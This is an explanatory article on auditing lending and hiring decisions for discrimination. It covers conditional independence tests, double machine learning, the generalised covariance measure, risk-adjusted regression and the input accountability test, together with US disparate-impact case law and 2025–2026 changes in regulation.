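Many standard tests meet a weaker requirement than the one Shah and Peters set. For any one population, the false-alarm rate settles at or below 5% as the sample grows, but there may be no single sample size large enough for every population. The ordinary t-test for an average is an example. Until recently, nobody knew whether a test of conditional independence could meet this weaker requirement and still detect every violation given enough data.

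*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) shows that for any test with only the weaker guarantee, and any margin, however small, there is a population in which the hypothesis is false but the test's long-run power stays below 5% plus that margin. This holds even if the auditor considers only violations with smooth densities.

The paper also has a positive half. Sutherland defines a measure of dependence, Δ, which runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0 exactly when the hypothesis is true, and gives an estimate of it that converges to the right value in every population. The analyst picks a threshold δ and rejects at random with probability

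0.05 + 0.95 × min(1, estimated Δ / δ)

As the data grow, if δ is 0.10 and the true Δ is 0.02, the power approaches 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24. If Δ is at least 0.10, it approaches 1. The limiting power is above 5% for any violation, but may be only slightly above for a weak one. If δ shrank to zero as the data grew, the test would eventually detect every violation, but Sutherland proves that for some population where the hypothesis is true, the false-alarm rate would keep returning to nearly 100%.

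This is of limited use to an auditor with one set of records, since the guarantee doesn't say how many applications are enough.

### False alarms in ordinary data

He and colleagues accept that nobody expects a real lender's decisions to depend on a thirtieth decimal place, but they argue that popular tests fail in practice because of a more ordinary problem. These tests usually predict each of the two quantities from the controls and check whether the residuals, or leftover parts, are related. If both predictions miss the same feature of the controls, both residuals contain it, and the test finds a relationship that isn't there.

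Their simulations used three controls and two quantities that were independent given those controls. In each of 100 runs, they fitted the predictions to 200 cases and ran a kernel test, which checks for many kinds of relationship between the residuals, on another 200. The nominal false-alarm rate was 5%, but the observed rate was 21% when both quantities depended on the same control and 10% when each depended on a different one. The standard errors are about four and three percentage points, respectively, so the 10% rate is weaker evidence of a problem.

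In a simpler simulation with one control variable, 1,000 training cases were enough to reduce false alarms to an acceptable level. Adding test cases without changing the predictions would increase false alarms, because the test would detect the shared errors more reliably. Fitting the predictions on separate data doesn't solve the problem, since the errors can still be correlated. Tuning the test for power can also increase false alarms, because the tuned test may detect the shared errors instead of a real signal.

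He and colleagues also reran a study of face photographs, which tested whether a region of the face helps to predict a person's age once the rest of the picture is known. With a network pretrained on a large image collection, the p-values stayed above 5%, so the region seemed not to matter. When they trained the same network from scratch, it predicted age less accurately and the p-values fell for every region.

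### Double machine learning

Double machine learning is a way of making the result much less sensitive to these errors. Let Y be 1 if the lender refuses an application, let D be 1 if the applicant is in group B, and let X be the rest of the file. The partly linear model is

Y = θD + g(X) + U

D = m(X) + V

Here θ is the difference between the groups in the chance of refusal, for people with the same file. The function g describes how the file affects refusals, and m gives the chance that someone with that file is in group B. Both can have any shape. U and V are noise terms that average zero for every file.

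*Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) shows that an auditor cannot reliably test for a group difference by estimating g with a learned model, subtracting it from the decisions, and comparing what remains between the groups. Learned models shrink and smooth their predictions, so part of g remains in the decisions. If the groups have different files, the auditor counts that part as a group difference, and this error usually falls more slowly than the standard error as the sample grows. In the paper's simulation, the estimates of θ were badly off centre even though the random forest had to learn only a smooth function of a few variables, which should have been easy.

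Their remedy uses two predictions:

1. Split the applications into two halves.
2. On the first half, train one model to predict refusals from X and another to predict group membership from X. Any learner will do.
3. For each person in the second half, subtract the predictions from the actual values. This gives a refusal residual and a group residual.
4. Swap the halves and repeat, so that everyone has both residuals.
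5. Regress the refusal residuals on the group residuals. The slope is the estimate of θ, and the usual standard error for such a regression (the version that allows for unequal noise) applies to it.

With linear regressions and no splitting, the slope is exactly the ordinary regression coefficient on group membership.

The savings example shows what the second prediction adds. The raw gap of 15 points between the groups came entirely from savings, so the correct θ is zero. Suppose a learner captures only 80% of the difference in refusal rates between people with and without savings, predicting 13% and 37% instead of 10% and 40%. Subtracting these predictions from the actual outcomes and comparing the groups leaves a gap of 3 points. Suppose the model for group membership is equally imperfect, predicting that 30% of people with savings and 70% of people without are in group B, when the correct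 figures are 25% and 75%. Regressing the refusal residuals on the group-membership residuals then gives an estimate of 0.8 points.

This is because the residual regression's remaining bias depends on the product of the two models' errors. If each model missed 10% of the pattern instead of 20%, the simple approach's bias would halve to 1.5 points, while the residual regression's would fall to a quarter, about 0.2 points. With 2,000 applications and 20% errors, a nominal 5% test would give a false positive about 38% of the time with the simple approach and about 7% of the time with the residual regression. With 20,000 applications and the same errors, the residual regression's rate would rise to about 22%, so the models have to become more accurate as the data grow.

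The bias in θ is negligible if the product of the two models' prediction errors shrinks faster than the standard error, which is of order n^(−1/2). This happens if both errors are of smaller order than n^(−1/4). With 10,000 applications, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and n^(−1/2) is 0.01, so, as a rough guide, each model can be off by several percentage points while θ is still accurate to about one percentage point. A less accurate model can also be offset by a more accurate one.

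Splitting the data deals with a different bias. A flexible model partly fits the noise in its training data, so its error for an applicant in that data contains some of that applicant's own noise. This noise doesn't average out when the auditor multiplies the residuals, and Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues construct a case in which it badly biases the estimate even though the model is very accurate. Their solution, cross-fitting, trains the model on one half of the applications and computes residuals on the other. The halves then swap roles, so every application is used for the final estimate.

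### When the learner is not good enough

An error below n^(−1/4) is much easier to reach than the n^(−1/2) of a correctly specified regression, but learned models can still fail to reach it. Shah and Peters calculate that, with d continuous controls and no simpler structure, at least one of m and g's counterpart (the overall refusal rate for each file) must be smooth enough to have roughly d/2 derivatives, or about five with ten controls. Simpler structure makes the required rate much easier to reach. The lasso reaches it if only a few variables matter, and forests and neural networks reach it under their own restrictions.

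Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, point out that many of these results don't cover standard software with its default settings. With many controls and no simplifying structure, no known method reaches the required convergence rate. An auditor can compare learners on held-out applications and use the one with the lowest error. But that error combines the model's mistakes with the randomness of the decisions, and she can't separate the two without assumptions.

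The choice of learner can change the conclusion. Ahrens and colleagues reanalysed data from an online job platform to estimate how the pay offered for a task affects how long it takes to fill, with the text of the task description among the controls. Learners that all seemed reasonable gave estimates different enough to support different economic conclusions. As with any sample splitting, the estimates also vary with the random split. In a dispute, it would therefore be sensible for both sides to agree beforehand on several learners and many splits, and to report all the results.

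### One average gap

The interval from double machine learning describes an average over many people. The partly linear model assumes that θ is the same for everyone. If it isn't, the slope is a weighted average of the gaps at different files. Each file's weight is proportional to its number of applicants multiplied by m(1 − m), where m is the chance that someone with that file is in group B. If 99% of the applicants with a file are in group B, each of them gets about 4% as much weight as an applicant whose file is evenly split between the groups.

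*Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (Flachaire and Picard, 2025) studies methods that economists use to split a pay gap into a part explained by people's characteristics and an unexplained part. The size of the unexplained part depends on what the analyst assumes people would have been paid under equal treatment.

Suppose the officers still refuse 10% of group A applicants with savings and 40% of those without, but now refuse 14% and 52% in group B. The gap is 4 points among applicants with savings and 12 points among those without. Overall, the officers refuse 17.5% of group A and 42.5% of group B, a raw gap of 25 points.

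| What the figure measures | Gap |
|---|---|
| Fall in group B's refusal rate if officers treated it like group A | 10 points |
| Rise in group A's refusal rate if officers treated it like group B | 6 points |
| Slope from regressing residual on residual | 8 points |
| Unexplained gap if officers applied the average refusal rate for each file to everyone | 6 points |

All four are correct for the same lender. With 2,000 applications, the 95% interval for the slope would run from about 3.7 to 12.3 points. With more data, the interval would narrow around 8, although no applicant faces a gap of 8. A person in group B with savings, for example, faces a gap of 4.

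The last row follows a proposal by the economist David Neumark. Flachaire and Picard show that it needs no comparisons where one group is almost absent, whereas for the first two rows the analyst must either extrapolate there or divide by a probability close to zero. Its drawback is that the average practice for each file already includes some of the unequal treatment. If the gap is the same for everyone, this proposal gives a smaller unexplained part than the other standard choices, so they warn against including controls that track group membership but are irrelevant to the outcome.

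Flachaire and Picard also find that the formula has to match the target. Neumark's version needs one regression that pools the two groups, and the others need a separate regression for each group. With the wrong one, the estimate loses its protection against first-order errors.

### The generalised covariance measure

Shah and Peters turn the same residuals into a test. For each applicant, the auditor multiplies the refusal residual by the group residual. Call the product R. The test statistic is

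T = √n × (average of R) / (standard deviation of R)

If the hypothesis is true and the predictions are good enough, T follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so the auditor rejects at the 5% level when T is beyond ±1.96. In the last example, R has an average of 0.015 and a standard deviation of about 0.18, so with 2,000 applications T is about 3.7 and the p-value is about 0.0003. The average of R is also the numerator of the double machine learning slope, and dividing it by the average squared group residual, 0.1875, gives the 8 points.

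The test's main condition is that the product of the two models' mean squared errors is of smaller order than 1/n, which again holds if each model's typical error is below n^(−1/4). The test is consistent with the impossibility theorem because it is valid only in populations where the learner can find the relevant patterns, and no learner would find a pattern hidden in the thirtieth decimal place. An auditor who uses the test has to defend a claim about how accurately the models predict, which is easier than defending a claim about the whole distribution of the data.

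Shah and Peters usually recommend running this test without splitting the data. When the hypothesis is true, they can prove the test is valid using the models' errors on the data used to fit them, and these errors are typically smaller than those on new cases. Double machine learning needs the split because it must also give a good interval when there is a gap.

The test can miss real differences. *Testing Conditional Independence via the Spectral Generalized Covariance Measure* (2025) notes that the test's null hypothesis is only that the covariance between the two quantities, given the controls, is zero on average. If officers refused group B 8 points more often among people without savings and 8 points less often among people with savings, the average of R would be zero, and the test would detect the difference no more often than its 5% false-alarm rate. The slope from double machine learning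 would also be zero. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, such cancellation is the only violation that the test misses however large the sample. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) points out that poor predictions can also weaken the signal in small samples.

Several newer tests look for differences that change sign across files. One weights files differently, and another uses kernels to compare residuals mainly between people with similar files. He and colleagues show that the covariance measure is nearly a special case of the kernel test that produced their false alarms, so the extra sensitivity carries a risk of false alarms. *The Generalised Kernel Covariance Measure* (Bergen, 2026) proposes a kernel test that works with many types of regression. In simulations with tree-based models, it often controlled false alarms better than competing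 tests and had similar or higher power.

Auditors can also test outputs other than yes-or-no decisions, such as rankings. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes Condor, a method for checking whether an opaque ranking still depends on a protected characteristic after accounting for the features relevant to the task. Condor measures this dependence differently, but the impossibility theorem still applies if those features are continuous.

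### Controls with few values

When the controls take only a limited number of values, the auditor doesn't need a learned model. She can shuffle the group labels among people with identical files and see how often the shuffled data have a gap as large as the real one. This gives an exact false-alarm rate at any sample size, and Sutherland proves that some tests for such controls also detect any violation given enough data.

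The test depends on finding people with identical files who belong to different groups and received different decisions. If a million different files are possible and equally common, 10,000 applications will contain about 50 matching pairs. About 25 of those pairs will have one person from each group, if the groups are equally large. At a refusal rate of 25%, the decisions will differ in only about nine of the 25.

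### A known chance of belonging to each group

The auditor can also test for equal treatment if she knows the probability that a person with a given file belongs to group B, which statisticians call the model-X setting. She draws an artificial group label for every applicant from the known probabilities, recalculates her test statistic, and repeats this many times. If 4 of 999 artificial data sets give a statistic at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 5/1,000 = 0.005. The test is exact for any sample size and any statistic, including one that uses a badly fitted neural network, although a bad model lowers the power.

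An auditor who sends a lender invented applications and assigns the names by tossing a coin knows these probabilities. For a lender's past applicants, she would have to estimate them. Niu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *Reconciling model-X and doubly robust approaches to conditional independence testing*, studied a common test of this type when the analyst estimates the probabilities from the same data. They found that it controls false alarms only if the analyst also predicts the outcome well enough, and that in large samples it is equivalent to the generalised covariance measure. The model-X approach therefore has no advantage in large samples unless the auditor knows the probabilities. In the paper's simulations, using a lasso to select variables and then refitting the model without the penalty greatly reduced false alarms for both tests.

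### Similar files

If risk and group membership change gradually with the file, people with similar files are nearly interchangeable. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Chen, Hore and Barber, 2026) studies tests that sort people into bins of similar files and shuffle only within bins. The auditor may look at the files when choosing the bins, but not at the groups or the decisions. The paper bounds how far the false-alarm rate can exceed its target in a finite sample, and the bound depends on how much the probabilities vary within a bin.

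Smaller bins make the comparison fairer. An earlier analysis recommended about n^(2/5) bins for n applications, or 40 for 10,000. Chen and colleagues show that an auditor can instead divide the 10,000 applications into 5,000 pairs and lose at most a constant factor in power when the probabilities vary smoothly.

Pairs also make the test easy to explain. Suppose that 60 pairs each contain one applicant from each group, with nearly identical files and different decisions. If the hypothesis is true, the refused person should be from group B in about half of the pairs. If the refused person is from group B in 40 of the 60, the p-value is about 0.013. The lender could reply that the files weren't identical and that the person from group B usually had slightly more debt, which would make 40 less surprising.

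*Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (Hore, Soloff and colleagues, 2026) offers a test that avoids this objection. It assumes only that the outcome tends to move in one direction as the controls increase, as in the paper's example, where better credit scores go with higher chances of loan approval. The auditor pairs each person from group B with someone from group A whose score is the same or lower. If only the score matters, the person from group B should be approved at least as often. So among pairs with different decisions, the refused person should be from group B at most half the time. If this happens in 40 of 60 such pairs, the one-sided p-value is 0.007. The p-value is valid at any sample size, and the test needs no learned model or tuning.

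The method loses statistical power because the higher scores of the group B members in the pairs may offset a small disadvantage. It also becomes hard to use with many controls, because a pair has to be in the right order on every one. With ten unrelated continuous controls, only about one random pair in a thousand would qualify.

### Gaps that differ between people

The average gap can be small even when the gap for a particular kind of applicant is large. If the auditor chooses the subgroups in advance, double machine learning can estimate a gap for each. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) does this for the gender pay gap, using US survey data from 2015 and the lasso for both predictions. Eleven interaction terms let the gap vary with education, region and experience. The largest increase in the gap is among the least educated workers, and the gap is also larger in the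 Midwest. The Midwest result is significant at the 5% level on its own, but it is weak evidence because the analysis tests eleven terms.

If nobody knows in advance who is worst affected, a learned model can search for them. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, developed a method for doing this in experiments. Take the lender that sent payment reminders to some borrowers, and suppose it chose them at random. The analyst uses half the data to train any model that predicts how much a reminder would help each borrower. She treats this model as a rough guide that may be wrong, and uses the other half to estimate three things:

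- whether borrowers with larger predicted effects really have larger effects, which she finds by fitting a straight line;
- the average effect in each of several groups, such as fifths, sorted by predicted effect;
- how the most and least affected borrowers differ in characteristics such as income.

These intervals are valid even if the model is bad, because they are for averages over groups fixed using the first half of the data. A bad model will sort people poorly and find little variation. A causal forest is meant to estimate the effect at each exact profile, which requires much stronger assumptions.

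One random split could give a lucky result, so the analyst repeats the process with many splits and reports the median estimate and the median p-value. For an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, the median p-value must be below 0.025. If there is no effect, each split has at most a 2.5% chance of a p-value that low, so on average at most 2.5% of splits produce one. The median is that low only if at least half the splits are, which can happen in at most 5% of samples. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) takes a different approach to the sorted groups, based on repeated sampling, and adds a test of whether the model put them in the right order.

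Both methods rely on random assignment. If an auditor assigned the group at random, for example by tossing a coin to choose the name on each invented application, she could use the first method to look for the kinds of applicants for whom the gap between groups is largest. With a lender's real records, she would have to estimate each person's chance of belonging to group B from the rest of their file, and the result would again depend on how accurate her models were.

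## Who counts as comparable, and what can a group difference prove about one person?

Double machine learning and related tests compare people with similar records. The auditor has to decide which characteristics to include in the comparison, and the data alone can't settle that. Even a correct estimate of the group difference doesn't show whether a particular refusal was discriminatory, and US courts have answered that question differently under different laws.

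### Too few controls and too many

In the savings example, differences in savings accounted for the whole 15-point gap in refusals. If savings help predict default, the gap was omitted-variable bias, the error from leaving out a relevant characteristic that differs between the groups.

If savings don't predict default, the officers were turning people away for a reason unrelated to repayment, and this lowered group B's approval rate by 15 points. Controlling for savings hides that effect. The law professor Ian Ayres named this error included-variable bias and illustrated it with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where the Supreme Court first accepted disparate-impact claims. Duke Power required a high-school diploma for better jobs, which shut out most of its Black employees, and the Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance. A regression that controlled for diplomas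 would have shown a smaller racial gap, even though the diploma rule was causing the gap.

The right controls depend on the legal theory. For disparate treatment, the auditor wants to know whether officers handled identical files differently, so she should control for everything they legitimately looked at, whether or not it bears on repayment. For disparate impact, she should control only for what bears on repayment. Double machine learning with the whole file as controls suits disparate treatment, but for disparate impact it can give a narrow, valid confidence interval for the wrong quantity.

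Some characteristics are hard to classify. A postcode may carry real information about a borrower's finances, but in a segregated city it also carries a lot about race. Ayres suggested keeping such variables but capping their coefficients at a justifiable level, which is difficult in practice because someone has to defend each cap.

### Comparing people with equal risk

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, replace the long list of controls with a single one, the person's risk. Their method, risk-adjusted regression, has three steps:

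1. Estimate each person's risk R from all the available information, including characteristics that track race.
2. Regress the decisions on R and group membership alone. The gap between two groups' coefficients is the measure of disparate impact.
3. Calculate how far that gap could move if the risk estimates were wrong by a given amount.

A characteristic such as savings then affects the comparison only to the extent that it predicts the outcome.

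They applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York City police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk a stopped person they suspect is armed, and 1.7% of frisks turned up a weapon. The researchers trained boosted trees on the frisks from 2008 and 2009 to predict whether a person had a weapon, then estimated the risk for all of the about 1.2 million people stopped in 2010 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the White pedestrians they stopped, 57% of Black pedestrians and 58% of Hispanic pedestrians.

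| What the comparison holds equal | Extra chance that officers frisked a Black or Hispanic pedestrian |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 to 14 points |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | 3 to 4 points |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | About 15 points |

The regression with every control gave a small gap because it adjusted for entries such as "furtive movements". Officers recorded these entries more often for some groups, but they did little to predict weapons. The risk-adjusted gap is larger than the raw gap because the White pedestrians in the data were more likely to be armed but less likely to be frisked.

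The standard errors were below 0.2 points, but they don't account for error in the risk estimates, which is the main uncertainty. Officers see things they don't write down, and nobody knows whether the people they didn't frisk had weapons. Jung and colleagues therefore computed the largest and smallest gaps consistent with a given average error in the estimates. To find a plausible size for that error, they deleted twenty yes-or-no entries about the circumstances of each stop and re-estimated the risks, which changed the estimates by 0.7 percentage points on average. With an error that large, the gap would still be at least 7.5 points for both groups.

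That is good evidence that unequal risk doesn't explain the gap. The evidence is weaker if the unrecorded things officers noticed matter much more than the twenty entries did. The analysis also covers only people whom officers had already stopped. If officers needed stronger grounds to stop White pedestrians, that could be why the White pedestrians in the data carried weapons more often.

A single average can also obscure a difference that changes direction with risk. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic pedestrians more often than low-risk Black pedestrians, but the reverse was true at high risk. The sign of the average difference therefore depends on how the analyst weights the risk levels. Jung and colleagues note that disparate-impact law has not settled how to treat such cases.

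The method can also miss a response that is out of proportion to the risk. Suppose savings are the only predictor of default at the invented lender, and 10% of people with savings default, compared with 12% of those without. Two applicants with the same risk then always have the same savings, so the risk-adjusted gap is zero, even though the officers refuse four times as many people without savings as with savings over a two-point difference in risk. In real data, other characteristics also affect risk, so some people with savings are as risky as some without, and comparing them would reveal the disproportion.

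### A score cannot be its own yardstick

A lender might argue that "similarly situated" applicants, the usual legal phrase for comparable people, are those with the same predicted risk. If the prediction is the lender's own score, the lender can't fail this test. Suppose it refuses everyone with a score of 0.20 or more. Any two applicants with the same score get the same decision, so the gap in refusal rates between groups at each score is exactly zero. The gap would still be zero if the lender had computed the score from shoe sizes, or had added 0.10 to the score of everyone in group B.

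Checking the score against actual defaults would expose a score with 0.10 added for group B, because it would overstate that group's default rate. But a score can be calibrated for both groups and still shut out good borrowers. Suppose a lender scores people only by neighbourhood. The default rate is 10% in the north and 25% in the south for both groups, so the scores are correct on average. The lender accepts everyone in the north and refuses everyone in the south. Payment records would show that, in both groups, half of the southern applicants have a 5% risk of default and half have a 45% risk, while in the north seven in eight have a 5% risk and the rest 45%. If 80% of group B and 20% of group A live in the south, the lender refuses 70% of the group B applicants with a 5% risk, but only 13% of the group A applicants with the same risk.

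An auditor can detect this only with information the lender ignored. If the lender's model already uses everything in the file, an auditor who trains a similar model on the same records will get nearly the same scores and find almost no gap. Any error in the records, such as a default the lender wrongly logged, will affect both models.

### Testing one input at a time

*Algorithmic Accountability*, by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, proposes checking a model's inputs instead of its decisions. The proposal is based on *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), in which a prison system had set minimum heights and weights for guards because it wanted strong ones. The Supreme Court accepted that strength could matter but rejected the minimums because the prison system had not shown how height and weight related to the strength the job required.

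Their input accountability test has two steps. The analyst regresses the input on the quantity that the business legitimately cares about:

height = α × strength + ε

Then she tests whether ε, the part of height that strength doesn't explain, is related to sex. If it is, the employer should drop height from the model. An input can pass the test even if it leads the employer to reject more women than men, as long as the difference comes entirely from strength.

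Bartlett and colleagues simulated 800 guards whose strength the prison had measured. After adjusting for strength, women were 35 percentage points less likely than men to reach the height cut-off, so height failed the test. A muscle measurement, built as strength plus unbiased noise, passed with a difference of 1.3 points and a standard error of 2.6. With two million simulated guards, the difference for the same muscle measurement was only 0.13 points but statistically significant. They conclude that an analyst with a very large data set has to consider the size of a difference as well as its statistical significance.

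The test relies on an unbiased measure of the target. Bartlett and colleagues describe a health-care algorithm that used the cost of care to measure how sick patients were. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients, so an input that tracked cost could pass the test and still disadvantage them. Risk-adjusted regression has the same problem.

In lending, the usual target is whether a borrower defaulted, and the input accountability test can then reject an input that would improve any risk model. Suppose that in both groups, 10% of people with savings default and 30% of people without savings do. As before, 75% of group A and 25% of group B have savings. Among borrowers who repay, 79% of group A have savings, compared with 30% of group B. Savings therefore fail the test, although a risk-adjusted regression would not flag a lender for using them. The methods disagree because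 Bartlett and colleagues compare people with the same outcome, while Jung and colleagues compare people with the same estimated risk beforehand. Bartlett and colleagues suggest measuring creditworthiness more fully, for instance from a borrower's cash flow, which should reduce the problem.

The test has a more serious weakness with learned models, because it can miss interactions between inputs. Suppose everyone in group A applies by phone at weekends and by computer on weekdays, everyone in group B does the reverse, and half of each group applies at weekends. Half of each group then applies by phone, so neither input alone is related to group membership and both pass. Yet a decision tree that splits on both can identify every applicant's group. Bartlett and colleagues suggest repeating the test for functions of the inputs, but they leave the details for later work. With 20 inputs there are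 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so testing each at the 5% level would produce dozens of false alarms. When a pair fails, it is also unclear which input the lender should drop.

### The four-fifths rule and significance tests

A disparate-impact case starts with a gap in outcomes between groups, and arguments about justification come later. Software developers often check for a gap with the four-fifths rule, which treats a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Four federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 to help decide which employers to investigate. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, stress that it has never been a legal definition of discrimination. Courts have mostly relied on significance tests instead, and some also ask whether the gap is large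 enough to matter.

The rule and the tests can disagree in either direction:

| Approvals, group A | Approvals, group B | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | z-score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 of 1,000 | 350 of 1,000 | 0.88 | Passes | 2.3 | 0.02 |
| 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0.60 | Fails | 1.3 | 0.20 |

The z-score is the gap divided by its standard error, which is calculated as if both groups had the same approval rate. With 20 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of four approvals. With 1,000 in each group, a gap of 50 is unlikely to be chance, though it may be too small to matter to a court. With 100,000 in each group, the difference between approval rates of 40% and 39.5% would also be statistically significant.

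The ratio also depends on whether the analyst counts approvals or refusals. The invented lender approved 82.5% of group A and 67.5% of group B, a ratio of 0.82, so it passes. But it refused people in group B almost twice as often as people in group A.

### Choosing the pool and the controls in court

*Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977) shows how much depends on the comparison group. Over two years, a school district outside St. Louis hired 405 teachers, 15 of them Black. Black teachers made up 15.4% of teachers in the surrounding area including the city of St. Louis, and 5.7% excluding it. On the larger figure, the district should have hired about 62 Black teachers, and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. On the smaller figure, the expected number was 23 and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations, which chance could explain. The Supreme Court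 sent the case back for the lower court to decide which labour market was relevant, a question that a better significance test would not have helped to answer.

In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), Black employees of North Carolina's agricultural extension service offered regressions in which they earned $331 a year less than white colleagues in 1974, and $395 less in 1975, after adjusting for education, length of service and job title. The appeals court refused to accept the regressions because they left out other factors that affected pay. The Supreme Court held that a missing variable normally affects how much weight a regression deserves, not whether a court may consider it, and that the plaintiffs only had to show that discrimination was more likely than not. The employer had listed other factors but had not shown that including them made the gap disappear.

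This is a sensible way to handle omitted-variable bias, since the employer usually holds the missing data. In the savings example, the lender would have to produce the savings figures and show that they close the gap. But a lender can abuse the rule by adding variables until the gap shrinks, so a court also has to ask whether each added variable bears on repayment.

### From the group to one person

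A gap between groups puts bounds on the probability that any one refusal was discriminatory, but the bounds can be far apart. The lender that approves 40% of group A and 35% of group B refuses 65 of every 100 people in group B. If the groups are otherwise comparable, equal treatment would have cut that to 60, so discrimination changed the outcome for at least 5 of the 65, or 8%. The number could be higher if the lender also approved some people in group B whom it would have refused under equal treatment, because those approvals would offset further discriminatory refusals. It can't be higher than 40 of the 65, or 62%, because equal treatment would have approved only 40 of every 100. Even though the gap is statistically significant, a refused person can't tell from it whether the chance that they lost out because of their group is nearer 8% or 62%.

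The Supreme Court faced this problem in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). Georgia had sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a white police officer. He relied on a study of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases by David Baldus and colleagues, who found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white, after adjusting for 39 non-racial factors. The Court assumed that the study was valid but ruled against McCleskey five to four, because the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection required him to prove that the decision-makers in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose. The majority reasoned that each jury is different and weighs many factors, and that the state has no practical chance to explain what a jury did.

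Justice Brennan's dissent applied the arithmetic above to cases about as serious as McCleskey's. Juries imposed death in roughly 34% of those cases when the victim was white and 14% when the victim was Black. So at least 20 of every 34 defendants sentenced to death for killing a white person, or 59%, would not have received that sentence if the victim had been Black. That exceeds the "more likely than not" standard of an ordinary civil case. The majority did not dispute the figures, but held that they could not prove discriminatory purpose.

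Employment law is more generous to individual claimants. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Court held that once the government proves that an employer regularly discriminated, courts presume that it discriminated against each person it turned down in that period. The employer, which has the records, must then show that it had a lawful reason in that person's case, so the statistics don't need to settle the individual case.

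### Identifying the policy

A gap alone doesn't prove disparate impact either. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a Dallas group complained that Texas gave too many tax credits for low-income housing in mainly Black neighbourhoods and too few in white suburbs. The Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, but that a plaintiff relying on a statistical gap must identify a policy of the defendant that causes it. The group lost when the case went back to the trial court, which found that the group had blamed the agency's general use of discretion without identifying a specific practice.

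It's unclear how this applies to a learned model. A lender applies its scoring model to everyone as a fixed rule, so a plaintiff could reasonably call the whole model the policy. A defendant will answer that the plaintiff must name the input responsible, which may be impossible when hundreds of inputs interact. Since 1991, the employment statute has let a plaintiff treat a whole decision process as one practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis. The Fair Housing Act has no such provision.

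### US law in late 2026

An executive order of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". A president can direct agencies but can't repeal statutes, so the order's effect depends on whether the liability comes from a statute.

| Area | Can a private person bring a federal disparate-impact claim? |
|---|---|
| Employment | Yes. Congress wrote the theory into the statute in 1991. |
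| Housing and mortgages | Yes, under *Inclusive Communities*. |
| Other credit | Disputed. The CFPB's rule denies it, and the Supreme Court has not ruled. |
| Programmes that receive federal money | No. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), only agencies could enforce it. |

The change is greatest for federally funded programmes, because disparate impact claims there rested only on agency regulations. The Justice Department rescinded its disparate impact provisions in December 2025 (National Apartment Association, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding its own (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department followed in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*,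 2026).

On January 14, 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development published a proposal to remove its regulations on discriminatory effects in housing, which would leave the details to the courts (HUD 2026). It does not appear to have issued a final rule. The *Inclusive Communities* decision would stand even if the regulations were removed.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These appear to be the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. By early October, the EEOC had also voted to rescind its guidance on employers' use of arrest and conviction records. Workers can still sue, but they may have less data. In July, ABC News' *US civil rights agency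 moves to end demographic data collection* (2026) reported that the agency wants to stop requiring tens of thousands of employers to file yearly reports on their workforce by race and sex.

For credit other than housing loans, the argument is about the text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB says that the employment and housing statutes mention the effects of a practice, while the credit statute only forbids discrimination "on the basis of" listed characteristics. It also worries that lenders would take race or sex into account to avoid liability for effects. Opponents of its reading cite a 1976 report in which a Senate committee told courts to use *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB replies that a committee report can't supply what the text lacks. Courts don't have to defer to the agency's reading, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges must interpret statutes for themselves.

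The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights group, and three other organisations filed the first suit against the rule in May. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law-firm blog, reports that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case and that the final brief is due on January 12, 2027. The blog expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court.

State law can fill some of the gap. NFHA (2026) reported that on September 17, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance that federal and state civil-rights protections in lending, housing and employment remain enforceable. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general had already reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. The state alleged, among other things, that Earnest's underwriting model used the average default rate at an applicant's college and that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic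 applicants.

### The European Union

The EU equivalent of disparate impact is called indirect discrimination. It occurs when a neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. For race and sex, the rules extend to services such as credit, but for age, disability, religion and sexual orientation, the EU-wide rules cover only employment. The directives set no numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule.

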